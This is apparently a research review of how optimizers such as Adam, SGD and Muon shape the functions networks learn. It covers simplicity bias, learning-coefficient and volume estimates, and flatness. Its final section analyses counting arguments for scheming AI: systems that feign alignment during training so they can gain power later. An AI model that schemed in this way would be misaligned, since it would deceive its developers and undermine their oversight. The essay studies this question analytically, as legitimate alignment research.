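The simple task is to separate two classes of points in a plane. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. In one version the centres are (−0.375, 0), (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is a sideways V that bends around the left-hand cluster.

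Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Gradient descent learned the vertical line, which ignores the vertical coordinate, while Adam learned a bent boundary. The table compares the boundaries that their theory gives for very wide networks, with x as the horizontal coordinate and y as the vertical one. It omits a small shift in the best boundary that depends on the width of the clusters.

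| | Boundary | Distance to left centre | Distance to right centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | x = 0 | 0.375 | 0.225 |
| Adam without running averages | 3x + \|y\| = 0 | 0.356 | 0.308 |
| Best possible | 2x + \|y\| = 0 | 0.335 | 0.335 |

The difference arises in the hidden units. Suppose a unit's output favours the right-hand class and its weights start out tilted slightly upwards. Both right-hand clusters pull the weights to the right, but one pulls them up and the other down, so the vertical pulls nearly cancel. If the horizontal part of the gradient is 20 times the vertical part, gradient descent moves the weights at about 3 degrees to the horizontal. The unit then responds more equally to the two clusters, which shrinks the vertical part further. Adam without its averages changes both weights by the same amount, however small the vertical part is, so it moves them at 45 degrees.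 Units that start with an upward tilt end up pointing diagonally up and the others diagonally down, and together they produce a bent boundary.

The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss that is linear in the network's output. It covers gradient descent with infinitely small steps from almost any starting direction, so lowering the learning rate would not bend gradient descent's boundary. For Adam with long running averages, the proof covers only clusters shrunk to single points, where Adam's boundary differs less from gradient descent's.

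The contrast also appeared with 5,000 training points, 1,000 hidden units and the usual cross-entropy loss, using learning rates of 0.1 for gradient descent and 0.0001 for Adam. At comparable training loss, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher, or about 0.6 points when the clusters were closer together. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how differently the two networks divide the plane.

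This result does not show that Adam departs from Bayesian sampling. With enough data, a posterior concentrates on the functions with the lowest expected loss, and the bent boundary is closer to the optimal boundary. Gradient descent may well therefore be further from the posterior than Adam is on this task.

### Misleading cues

Adam failed on the task that Wilson and colleagues constructed because it moved all weights equally, and most of the features there were useless on new examples. Moving all weights equally should help when a feature with a weak gradient is the more reliable one. Vasudeva and colleagues tested this on data in which an easy cue predicts the label during training but not afterwards.

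In one experiment, a small network had to tell the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2. Every training image of a 0 had a red patch in the corner, and every other training image had a green one. The researchers swapped the colours in the test images. Another task placed a digit above a photograph of a car or a truck. The vehicle always determined the label, while the digit matched the label in 95 per cent of the training images. A third task used 50 yes-or-no inputs. A rule combining eight of them reliably gave the label, and a single misleading input had a correlation of 0.9 with the label.

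| | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with swapped patches: accuracy | 66.6% | 86% |
| Vehicles: accuracy on the worst group | 0.81 ± 0.38% | 14.17 ± 3.15% |
| Vehicles: the same, after refitting the last layer | 71.04 ± 0.63% | 84.66 ± 0.18% |
| Yes-or-no inputs: accuracy | 89.58 ± 1.92% | 97.87 ± 0.69% |
| Yes-or-no inputs: correlation with the reliable rule, after refitting | 0.51 ± 0.08 | 0.87 ± 0.03 |

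"Refitting" means retraining only the last layer, on suitable data, to test what the earlier layers have learned. The network trained with SGD had learned a lot about vehicles but hardly used it when the digit conflicted with the vehicle. The network trained with Adam had learned more about vehicles, but it also classified most of the conflicting images by the digit. Adam also had better worst-group accuracy on four standard photo and text datasets with misleading cues.

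These gaps are much larger than the stated spreads, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain them. If Adam and SGD produce such different distributions on the same task, at most one can match the posterior exactly, but the comparison gives no direct evidence about which. For the coloured patches, the architecture view suggests SGD, because "look at the patch" is a very simple function that fits all the training data and so may have a large volume. That would be the reverse of the three-cluster task.

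The choice of test inputs matters because a network that uses the patch and one that uses the digit could count as the same function if the patches kept their training colours instead of being swapped.

Vasudeva and colleagues note that a preference for simple features can improve accuracy on new data from the same source, and they do not claim that Adam is better in general.

### When the advantage disappears

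Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, asked which training conditions preserve such differences between optimizers. They trained small ReLU networks using momentum SGD, Adam and Muon, and used validation data to choose each optimizer's learning rate and stopping point.

One of their tasks is parity, in which the label is the product of k hidden signs, so knowing all but one of them is no help in predicting it. The eight-input rule in the earlier experiment is easier to learn gradually, because its first input alone helps to predict the label. On parity, all three optimizers did well up to k = 8, but their accuracies then diverged. At k = 10, accuracy was 84.8 per cent for SGD with momentum, 78.1 for Adam and 75.0 for Muon. At k = 11, the figures were 63.4, 55.8 and 52.3 per cent, in the same order. From k = 13 upwards, all three were near chance, although the best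 possible predictor would still have exceeded 90 per cent.

So Adam's tendency to use more features does not make it better at learning every complex rule. Adam may need each part of the rule to produce its own consistent gradient, even a weak one, as happens with a staircase of simpler rules but not with parity.

Zhang and Liu also studied inputs unrelated to the label. In a finite training set, each of these inputs still correlates slightly with the label by chance. With 3,000 examples and 3,000 irrelevant inputs of unit variance, each correlation is typically about 0.02, but their squares sum to about 1. A network can use these chance correlations to fit its training data. To prevent this, Zhang and Liu froze the first-layer weights attached to irrelevant inputs at their random starting values. The table gives percentage accuracy on two difficult subsets.

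| | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare pattern, all weights trained | 55.6 | 56.0 | 67.6 |
| Rare pattern, background weights frozen | 84.9 | 88.6 | 84.4 |
| Fourth-stage rule, all weights trained | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Fourth-stage rule, irrelevant weights frozen | 70.6 | 68.5 | 69.0 |

Muon led SGD by 12 points on the rare pattern when all weights could change, but the lead disappeared when the background weights were fixed. The lead shrank by 12.2 to 13.0 points in each of three random seeds, so seed variation does not explain the change. On the fourth-stage rule, removing the irrelevant inputs after training did not help, so the damage must happen during training, when the background weights adapt.

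This is good evidence that an optimizer's advantage can depend on details that have little to do with its update rule. It is weaker evidence about posteriors, because the researchers selected networks by validation performance rather than comparing them at equal training loss. Freezing weights also changes the posterior by removing many of the ways a network could fit the data.

### The spread between random seeds

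If Adam and SGD sampled the same posterior, a network trained with Adam would differ from one trained with SGD about as much as two networks trained with the same optimizer differ from each other. Any claim that the optimizer changes the function therefore needs to be judged against the variation between random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) applied this yardstick to financial data. Their networks predicted how much an S&P 500 stock's price would fluctuate the next day from its fluctuations over the previous 100 days. They trained four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, using 13 seeds for each combination, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each.

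The test errors were very close. For the fully connected network, the normalised squared error was 0.575 with Adam and 0.578 with SGD, compared with 0.575 for ordinary linear regression. Only 7 of the 66 pairs of configurations differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. Since failing to find a difference does not establish equality, the researchers also tested whether the errors in each pair were equal to within 0.005, and 31 of the 66 pairs passed.

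They then measured the distance between two networks as the root-mean-square difference between their predictions on 564,795 held-out observations. The typical forecast error on the same scale is about 0.63.

| Architecture | Two Adam runs | Two SGD runs | Adam against SGD | Adam against SGD, same start and data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.040 | 0.075 | 0.076 | 0.059 |
| Convolutional | 0.048 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.056 |
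| LSTM | 0.048 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 0.087 |
| Transformer | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0.053 |

For the first three architectures, an Adam network was no further from an SGD network, within the uncertainty, than two SGD networks typically were from each other. The gap was clearly larger than both seed spreads only for the transformer, where it was 1.30 times the larger spread (95 per cent interval 1.09 to 1.56).

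Adam and SGD may still have had different distributions of outcomes in the other architectures. Two SGD runs of the fully connected network differed from each other almost twice as much as two Adam runs did. Samples from a single posterior would show the same spread whichever optimizer produced them. Some of SGD's extra spread in the convolutional and LSTM networks probably comes from runs that ended with unusually high error.

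The last column comes from a separate experiment with three sets of starting weights. Adam and SGD started from the same weights and used the data in the same order. They ended between 1.7 and 5.3 times as far apart as two runs of the same optimizer from different starting weights. Cortesi and colleagues conclude that random initialisation cannot explain the difference.

That conclusion is right for a given start, but much of the increase in the ratio comes from a smaller seed spread in the denominator. For the fully connected network, the larger of the two seed spreads fell from 0.075 to 0.018, while the distance between Adam and SGD fell only from 0.076 to 0.059. All the matched runs used one data order, so their seed spread leaves out the variation that different orders cause. The experiment shows that the optimizer changes which function a particular start leads to. A posterior account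 is about the distribution over all starts and data orders, so the full seed spread is the better comparison for it.

The networks also did not reach quite the same training loss. In the matched runs, the fully connected network had a mean squared error of 0.4388 with SGD and 0.4471 with Adam on the data used for fitting. With 2.29 million training observations, even this small difference would make the SGD network's likelihood about 10⁹³⁰⁰ times higher if the errors were independent and Gaussian. By the free energy formula, Adam's solution would then have the higher posterior probability only if its local learning coefficient were about 1,500 lower than that of SGD's solution. Both figures are too high, because stocks tend to move together, which makes the effective number of observations smaller. Even so, two solutions that look equally good to a practitioner can have very different posterior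 probabilities.

The differences can matter in practice. The researchers built portfolios from the forecasts. Before trading costs, two of the fully connected networks produced nearly the same return relative to risk, but one required about 55 per cent more trading than the other.

### Whether tuning explains the difference

A poor learning rate or too little weight decay can make an optimizer appear to have a bias of its own. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) give a clear example. They trained a nine-layer residual network on small photographs, varied the scale of the starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5 times a standard value, and measured how much average test accuracy changed across these scales.

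With a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, SGD fitted more than 99.5 per cent of the training examples at every starting scale, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest. Under the same settings, test accuracy varied by 4.3 points with Adam, 4.7 with AdamW and 4.0 with Muon. Adam had no weight decay, so weight decay can't be the reason its test accuracy depended so little on the starting scale.

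Das and colleagues acknowledge that a learning rate of 0.001 is not well tuned for SGD, and they tested whether other settings would change the result. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the best and worst average accuracy across scales. Some of the intermediate SGD settings had only one run per scale.

| Optimizer and learning rate | Batches of 16 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
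| SGD, 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD, 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, 0.01, with an L2 penalty of 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

Training SGD at the low learning rate for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 barely helped. But a standard recipe of momentum, a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay and altered copies of the training images eliminated the difference between the smallest and largest scales when the batch size was 128. Test accuracy was 94.2 per cent, the highest in the study. Most of the apparent difference between Adam and SGD therefore came from the training recipes.

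The other studies meet this objection to different degrees. The theorem about the three clusters does not depend on a tuned learning rate for gradient descent. Zhang and Liu selected learning rates separately for each optimizer and condition. Cortesi and colleagues tuned both the learning rate and weight decay, which makes the accuracy comparison fair but gave the optimizers different L2 penalties. The fully connected network had a penalty of 0.01 under Adam and 0.0018 under SGD, and the transformer had none under Adam and 0.00015 under SGD. Since the penalty acts as a prior, the two optimizers had different target posteriors. Using the same penalty for both would not fully solve this, because Adam would rescale it.

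Cortesi and colleagues also continued training a fitted SGD network for 20 epochs, once at the same learning rate and once at a tenth of it. The two networks' predictions were 0.055 apart, almost as far apart as those of the networks that Adam and SGD produced from the same start. Changing SGD's learning rate can therefore alter the function nearly as much as replacing SGD with Adam. Mingard and colleagues similarly found that changing the batch size could alter Adam's results as much as changing the optimizer.

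### Forgetting the starting weights

Das and colleagues explain the effect of the starting scale by estimating how quickly different parts of training erase it. SGD's batch noise erases it at a rate proportional to η²/b per step, where η is the learning rate and b the batch size. An L2 penalty λ does so at a rate proportional to λη, and Adam's rescaling at a rate proportional to η. With η = 0.001 and b = 128, η²/b is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, more than 100,000 times smaller than η. This would explain why longer training at the low learning rate hardly helped SGD. They present these rates as a guide, not a theorem about deep networks.

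The simplest model has two weights, a and b, whose product must fit a target. Gradient descent with tiny steps leaves a² − b² unchanged, so the solution depends on where training started. Adam does not preserve this quantity. But sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, moves both weights by the same amount when both are positive, which leaves a − b unchanged. In this model, then, rescaling the gradients changes how the solution depends on the starting point but does not entirely remove that dependence.

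These networks use batch normalisation, which suggests a more direct explanation. If the weights of a normalised layer are 25 times larger, the layer's normalised output stays the same and its gradient becomes 25 times smaller. Each SGD step is then 625 times smaller relative to the weights. Adam's step doesn't shrink with the gradient, so it is only 25 times smaller relative to the weights. SGD at a low learning rate may therefore hardly change these layers when the starting weights are large, even though the network as a whole fits the training data.

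Das and colleagues go further, arguing that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the parameter-function map at initialisation. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the scale of the initial weights barely changes the function prior in these networks. Normalisation cancels the scale in most layers, and scaling up the output layer's weights doesn't change which class has the largest output, except through the layer's fixed-size biases. In the tanh networks of Mingard and colleagues, by contrast, larger weights made the prior much less biased towards simple functions.

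None of these four studies compared its trained networks with a Bayesian posterior computed for the same task. Even without computing the posterior for the photographs, though, we can predict that if the function prior barely depends on the starting scale, the posterior's average accuracy should be nearly the same at every scale. With SGD at the low learning rate, accuracy varied by 26 points across scales but by less than one point between seeds, so this version of SGD can't have matched the posterior at every scale. Adam and well-tuned SGD both come much closer to the predicted pattern. Their results are compatible with sampling from the posterior, but also with an optimizer that ends at the same function every time.

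## What volume and learning-coefficient measurements show about Adam-trained networks

Researchers can also measure the size of the region of weight space around a single trained network. Scherlis and Belrose conjecture that adaptive optimizers partly reduce the advantage of large volumes. If so, Adam's solutions should lie in smaller regions than SGD's at the same training loss.

These measurements often use Adam-style rescaling (preconditioning), but the success of an Adam-like measuring tool is no evidence that training with Adam resembles Bayesian sampling. Preconditioning during training changes the path of the weights, so it can change which network comes out, whereas during measurement it only helps to explore the surroundings of a network that has already been trained. Researchers can measure an SGD-trained network with an Adam-like tool, or an Adam-trained network with one without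 preconditioning.

### Estimating a learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient λ says how fast the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the loss tolerance falls. Nobody can measure that volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Edmund Lau and colleagues therefore proposed an estimate in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) that needs only the loss at weights near the solution:

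1. Start at the trained weights w₀ and run Langevin dynamics on small batches, with an added pull back towards w₀ that keeps the run nearby.
2. Discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest.
3. Subtract the loss at w₀ and multiply by nβ.

$$\hat\lambda(w_0)=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w_0)\big)$$

Here n is the number of examples and β, usually 1/log n, is an inverse temperature. The estimate works because the weights can move further in a flatter region without raising the loss. If the volume with excess loss below ε grows as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, the sampler spends time at excess loss ε in proportion to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$. The average excess loss is then λ/(nβ), so multiplying it by nβ gives λ. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,400, and a solution with λ = 1,000 would have an average excess loss of about 0.014.

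With small batches and finite steps, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) checks SGLD, the minibatch version of Langevin dynamics, against a slower method that corrects the error from finite step sizes by accepting or rejecting each step. The two gave similar estimates, and SGLD was much faster on large datasets. This agreement is some evidence for SGLD's accuracy, but both methods started from the same weights and used the same step size, so they could share an error, for instance if neither moved far enough to explore the flattest directions.

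### A benchmark with known answers

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested samplers on deep linear networks, where the learning coefficient λ is known exactly. Each of these networks is equivalent to a single matrix, the product of its weight matrices, and many different weight settings give the same product. The smallest example has two weights, a and b, whose product must be zero. Its loss is a²b², and its minima form a cross.

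The existing theory does not guarantee that Langevin samplers work on such networks. With gradient steps of size 0.01 on the loss w⁴, a weight at 8 jumps to about −12.5, then to about 65, and each further jump is larger. A noisy run that continues for long enough will reach a point from which it diverges like this. Convergence proofs usually exclude the problem by assuming that the gradient grows no faster than linearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that this assumption fails for deep linear networks with two or more layers.

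One study compared five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million weights, starting each run at a solution with a known learning coefficient, λ. The samplers were plain SGLD, a version that rescales its steps like RMSProp, a version that resembles Adam, and two methods that use momentum. On the most degenerate solutions, where λ is lowest, all five could give accurate estimates on average at some step size, but plain SGLD did so only at step sizes where many of its runs broke down. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, their estimates varied less, and they were better at ranking solutions by λ. Their advantage was clear at one million and ten million weights, less clear at 100,000, and narrower at 100 million.

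The steepest direction limits the step size, so plain SGLD explores flat directions slowly. Dividing by the typical gradient size speeds this up, as it does in training with Adam. A sampler with a fixed preconditioner still has the same target distribution, so this rescaling makes the measurement faster without changing λ.

The adaptive samplers did worse on more typical solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland could test these only in networks with up to about 10,000 weights, where the RMSProp and Adam versions consistently overestimated λ while plain SGLD and the momentum methods were accurate. They have no explanation for this. One possible source of upward bias is that the preconditioner changes with the weights. Without the Langevin correction term, this makes the sampler spend too much time where the loss is steep. In the extreme case where the preconditioner is one over the size of the current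 gradient, an uncorrected sampler would estimate λ as 1 instead of 1/2 for a quadratic loss in one weight. Averaging gradients over many steps makes this effect much smaller, and the effect would not explain why the overestimate was milder at the most degenerate solutions.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured attention heads in a small transformer, where the true λ is unknown. The RMSProp version of SGLD gave more consistent estimates over training than plain SGLD. When its step size was too large, it failed visibly, whereas plain SGLD could return a wrong but plausible number. These results make the RMSProp version a better tool for language models, but they don't establish that its estimates for those models are accurate. Ordinary networks can also be degenerate in ways that deep linear networks cannot.

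### Learning coefficients of networks trained with different optimizers

The closest published comparison of optimizers is between SGD and entropy-SGD, a variant designed to find wide low-loss regions. Lau and colleagues used each to train a network with 1.9 million weights on handwritten digits, with the same learning rate, momentum and batch size. Both solutions had an estimated λ of around 1,000, compared with the 950,000 expected if the loss were quadratic in every direction. The estimate was lower for entropy-SGD, as they had expected. So changing the optimizer can detectably change λ, at least when the new optimizer is designed to find wide regions.

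Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the learning coefficient λ between SGD and Adam runs that reach the same training loss and differ only in the optimizer. Hennick and De Baerdemacker related λ to how far the weights moved under each optimizer, which is a different question. So there is no direct evidence from learning coefficients about whether Adam ends in more or less degenerate regions than SGD.

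Such a test would need care, because training often stops before the weights reach a minimum. The estimate subtracts the loss at w₀, so if a sampler can move downhill from w₀, the result comes out too low or even negative. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the effect when the loss is a plain slope with gradient g. The estimate is then

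$$-(n\beta)^2h^2\lVert g\rVert^2$$

where h is the distance scale set by the pull towards w₀. With 50,000 examples, h = 0.1 and a gradient of size 0.01, a slope alone gives an estimate of about −21. If the gradient is five times larger, the estimate is about −530. Suppose Adam and SGD reach the same training loss but one of them still has a larger gradient. Their estimates could then differ by hundreds for a reason that has nothing to do with degeneracy.

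Another method uses the variance of the loss along the sampler's path, so it doesn't need the loss at w₀. In the distribution described above, this variance is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying it by (nβ)² also gives λ. Batch noise adds to the variance, and Cai estimates how much by evaluating the loss repeatedly at the same weights. In networks trained with SGD on handwritten digits, noise accounted for 77.5 per cent of the raw variance at the fortieth pass through the data. With the noise subtracted, the measure fell and then rose during training in all five runs, whereas the raw variance kept falling between passes 40 and 100. A plain slope adds (nβ)²h²‖g‖² to the corrected measure, the opposite of its effect on the method that uses the loss at w₀. If the two methods disagree about a checkpoint, one likely reason is that the checkpoint isn't at a minimum.

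### Measuring volume along random directions

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the size of the region itself. They count nearby weights as equivalent if their predictions differ from the trained network's by less than a small amount, usually 0.01 nats of Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged over a set of inputs. This is stricter than asking for low loss, because two networks with the same loss can make different predictions. The estimate takes four steps:

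1. Pick a random direction u in weight space.
2. Search along it for the distance r(u) at which the divergence reaches the limit.
3. Raise that distance to the power d, the number of weights.
4. Average over many directions and multiply by a constant that depends only on d.

In two dimensions, this means that area equals π times the average squared radius. The method assumes that the region has no gaps between the trained network and the boundary, so it ignores any equivalent weights beyond the first boundary crossing.

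When a network has many weights, almost all random directions miss most of the volume. Suppose a region in 1,000 dimensions is an ellipsoid that extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball with radius 10, the geometric mean. But a random direction has roughly equal components along the short and long axes, so it leaves the region after only about 1.4 units. A volume estimate based on that distance is typically too small by about 850 orders of magnitude.

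Scherlis and Belrose therefore tilt the search towards flatter directions. They multiply u by a preconditioner P with determinant 1 to get v = Pu, measure the distance along v, and average

$$\frac{r(v/|v|)^d}{|v|^d}$$

Dividing by $|v|^d$ corrects for choosing flat directions more often, so the average still equals the true volume. In the example, the ideal P stretches the long axes by a factor of 10 and shrinks the short ones by a factor of 10. The distance along v is then always 10|v|, so every direction gives exactly 10¹⁰⁰⁰ before multiplying by the constant.

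For large networks, they build the preconditioner P from Adam's second moments. During training, Adam already computes a running average of each weight's squared gradient, which roughly indicates the curvature along that weight. On a network with 4,810 weights, this preconditioner gave much larger estimates than using none, and about as large as those from preconditioners based on the curvature of each weight. Using the full matrix of curvatures barely helped, even though it would be ideal if the region were a perfect ellipsoid. They suspect that the flattest directions close to the network may not line up with the longest directions of the region.

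The larger estimates are almost certainly more accurate. Since the estimator is right on average and never negative, the chance that it overestimates the volume by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ is at most one in 10¹⁰⁰. Underestimates are common because a sample of a few hundred directions usually misses the rare ones that contribute most of the average. The reported figures are therefore best read as lower bounds, and Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close they are to the true volumes.

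If a researcher used Adam's stored second moments as a preconditioner when measuring the Adam network but had no equivalent for an SGD network, the Adam estimate could be larger only because its lower bound was tighter. Scherlis and Belrose recognise the general problem and report estimates without a preconditioner alongside the others. A fair comparison of the two networks would also need to compute the preconditioner in the same way for both.

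### Pythia and a deliberately overfitted network

Scherlis and Belrose applied the method to Pythia 31M, a small language model trained with Adam. They estimate that weights drawn from the initialisation distribution would match its behaviour about once in

$$10^{3.6\times10^{8}}$$

draws. That corresponds to some 1.2 billion bits of information, or about 39 bits per weight. Because the volume is a lower bound, the true amount of information could be smaller.

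The measured volume depends on how far the weights are from zero as well as on the size of the region around them. Under a Gaussian initialisation, a small region is less probable the further it lies from zero. If the typical weight of a network this size were two standard deviations from zero instead of one, the probability of an equally wide region would fall by about 20 million orders of magnitude. Weight decay keeps weights small, so AdamW could produce a larger measured volume than Adam without finding a flatter region.

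The estimated volume dropped rapidly early in training, then declined smoothly and roughly exponentially. Scherlis and Belrose expected this, since a network that has learned more should take more information to describe. The estimates with and without Adam's second moments followed parallel curves, so the trend does not come from the preconditioner.

The measured volume changed roughly as the d/2 power of the divergence limit, as it would for an ordinary quadratic bowl. At that rate, reducing the limit tenfold would shrink Pythia's volume by about 15 million orders of magnitude. Learning coefficients, by contrast, are usually far below d/2. The paper suggests that the difference arises because it measures changes in predictions instead of loss, or because the Gaussian prior cuts off flat directions. The estimator could also produce d/2 scaling when the true volume doesn't follow it. If half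 the weights had no effect, nearly every random direction would still include some weights that did, so the distance to the boundary would still shrink as the square root of the limit and each sample would follow the d/2 power.

For their other main result, Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, one normally and one "poisoned" by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still had low training loss but generalised worse, and its estimated volume was smaller, with or without the preconditioner. The difference also appeared when they measured volume on ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved almost identically. The poisoned network's volume had been larger for much of training. It fell below the other network's at around 30,000 steps, when the loss on ordinary held-out images and the loss on the poison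 images also diverged sharply.

Although this compares two lower bounds, it is good evidence that volume and generalisation can go together. It doesn't show that training selects solutions for their volume. The poisoned network ended in a smaller region because minimising its loss meant giving bad answers on the extra images. Pythia also moved into less and less probable regions because doing so reduced its loss.

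Even an exact volume describes only the solution that training reached. In the earlier example with one weight, the wide stretch has four times the volume of the narrow one, but 60 per cent of runs end in the narrow one. Researchers would have to compare the volumes of solutions with equal loss and count how often training reaches each to find out whether volume affects selection. Neither the Pythia measurements nor the image-classifier measurements provide those counts.

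### Flatness under Adam

Before these methods existed, researchers mostly used flatness as a local stand-in for volume. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues showed that training with Adam could break the correlation between flatness and generalisation. They defined sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a small box around the solution, divided by one plus the loss at the solution, and flatness as the inverse of sharpness.

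To get networks that all fit the same training data but generalised differently, they added varying numbers of wrongly labelled examples to the training set and trained until the networks made no errors on the correctly labelled ones. One task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with 500 correctly labelled training images. Another was to tell cars from cats in small photographs, with 5,000.

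With plain SGD, flatter solutions tended to generalise better, though with a lot of scatter. With Adam, that relationship broke down in a small fully connected network on both the digit and photograph tasks. It also broke down on the digits with Entropy-SGD, even though that optimizer is designed to find flat regions. But the logarithm of the function prior, log P(f), predicted test accuracy almost exactly as well as it had under SGD. Test accuracy changed little with the optimizer. The contrast between SGD and Adam was weaker in ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, on the photographs, so the breakdown is not a general property of Adam.

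It would be easy to read the success of log P(f) as evidence that Adam samples functions in proportion to their prior. But the bound that Zhang and colleagues use to motivate the measure does not mention the optimizer. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples, every function that fits them satisfies

$$\text{error}\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(f)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{m}$$

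For m = 500 and δ = 0.05, a function with a prior of 10⁻⁵⁰ has an error of at most 24 per cent, and one with a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ has an error of at most 47 per cent. These bounds apply whether the function was found by SGD, Adam or chance. Even if an optimizer were strongly biased towards functions with a low prior, log P(f) might still predict how well each one generalises. Zhang and colleagues also calculated log P(f) from the network's predictions using a Gaussian process, so it could not reflect changes Adam made to the weights that left those predictions the same.

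Sharpness does respond to such changes. Suppose two weights start at a = 2 and b = 0.1 and must reach a product of 1, with loss (ab − 1)²/2. Gradient descent in tiny steps ends at about (2.06, 0.49), and sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, at about (2.33, 0.43). Both solutions compute the same function, but the largest curvature is 4.5 at gradient descent's solution and 5.6 at sign descent's. Similar differences in how Adam balances the layers of a network might explain some of the breakdown, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

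Sharpness can change while the function stays the same. In one experiment, multiplying one layer's weights by 5.9 and dividing the next layer's by the same number left the network's answers unchanged but made its sharpness jump. Further training quickly brought it back down. Sharpness also fell as training continued after the network had fitted all its data, because the loss kept shrinking while the answers stayed the same.

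The local learning coefficient doesn't change under this kind of rescaling, so it is a better basis than sharpness for comparing SGD with Adam. Estimates of it can still change, because the pull that keeps the sampler near the solution is equally strong in every direction and does not rescale with the layers.

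## What follows for counting and simplicity arguments about learned goals

An AI system that behaves exactly as its developers want throughout training might have the goal they intended, or it might have another goal and behave well only because this will help it gain power later. Carlsmith (2023) calls the second kind a schemer in *Scheming AIs*. Both kinds fit the training data, so something other than the data must determine which one training produces. Some of the best-known arguments about scheming treat training as a draw from all the systems that fit.

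### The counting argument

In one of Carlsmith's examples, training rewards a system for collecting gold coins. To do well without scheming, the system must want something fairly specific: the coins, the reward itself, or something that nearly always comes with the coins. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to collect coins until it has more power. More of the systems that do well are therefore schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we will probably get an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

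Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and says it tacitly assumes that SGD selects as if from a uniform distribution over the individual models that earn high reward. He doubts this assumption because schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that could matter to training. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal. If each gradient step can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps' worth of selection for non-schemers would cancel that ratio, and large training runs take far more steps than that. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which scheming deserves substantial probability because there are many ways to become a schemer and no clear reason training would avoid them all. Overall, he puts the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed system that understands its own training, is somewhat better than human level, and was trained by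 standard methods.

Exact Bayesian sampling would not support the strict argument either, because a posterior weights each goal by both its volume and how well it fits the training data. A volume ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ in favor of schemers is equivalent to a difference of about 69 nats in total log loss. With a million training examples, the ratio would be offset if the average loss were only 0.00007 nats lower for non-schemers.

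Hubinger (2022), in *How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment?*, made an earlier version of the argument and gave evidence for the sampling premise. He considered whether training runs on the same data can end at very different models depending on the path each run takes, or whether the path hardly matters and every run converges on essentially the same simple solution. He leaned slightly towards the second view, partly because of experiments by Mingard and colleagues, which he took to show that the bias of training comes mostly from the distribution of random initial weights and the way weights map to functions.

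Hubinger then compares three kinds of model to three people who follow the Bible. Christ follows it because he has God's own values, Luther because he wants to do whatever it says, and Pascal because he fears punishment. There is essentially one possible Christ, several Luthers, and a huge number of Pascals, since a Pascal can care about anything. He concludes that a Pascal, the counterpart of a schemer, probably takes the fewest bits to specify.

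Even for SGD, the experiments are not enough to support this argument. They would count a schemer and a non-schemer as the same function if both gave the same answers on the 100 or so test inputs, so we couldn't use agreement between training and the posterior to infer how often training produces each one.

### The comparison with overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) objects that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Its example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training set. The share of these functions that get even half the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet networks trained on this task do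 generalise.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite work by Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do this. These networks performed at or near chance on new data, and many had weights close to those of a normally trained network with 98.5 per cent test accuracy.

Belrose and Pope argue that counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. The rule gives each of a die's six faces a probability of one sixth, but if we apply it to the die's continuous range of orientations instead, it treats coming to rest on a corner as being as likely as any other orientation, though this almost never happens. They apply the same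 objection to the hazy argument, and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

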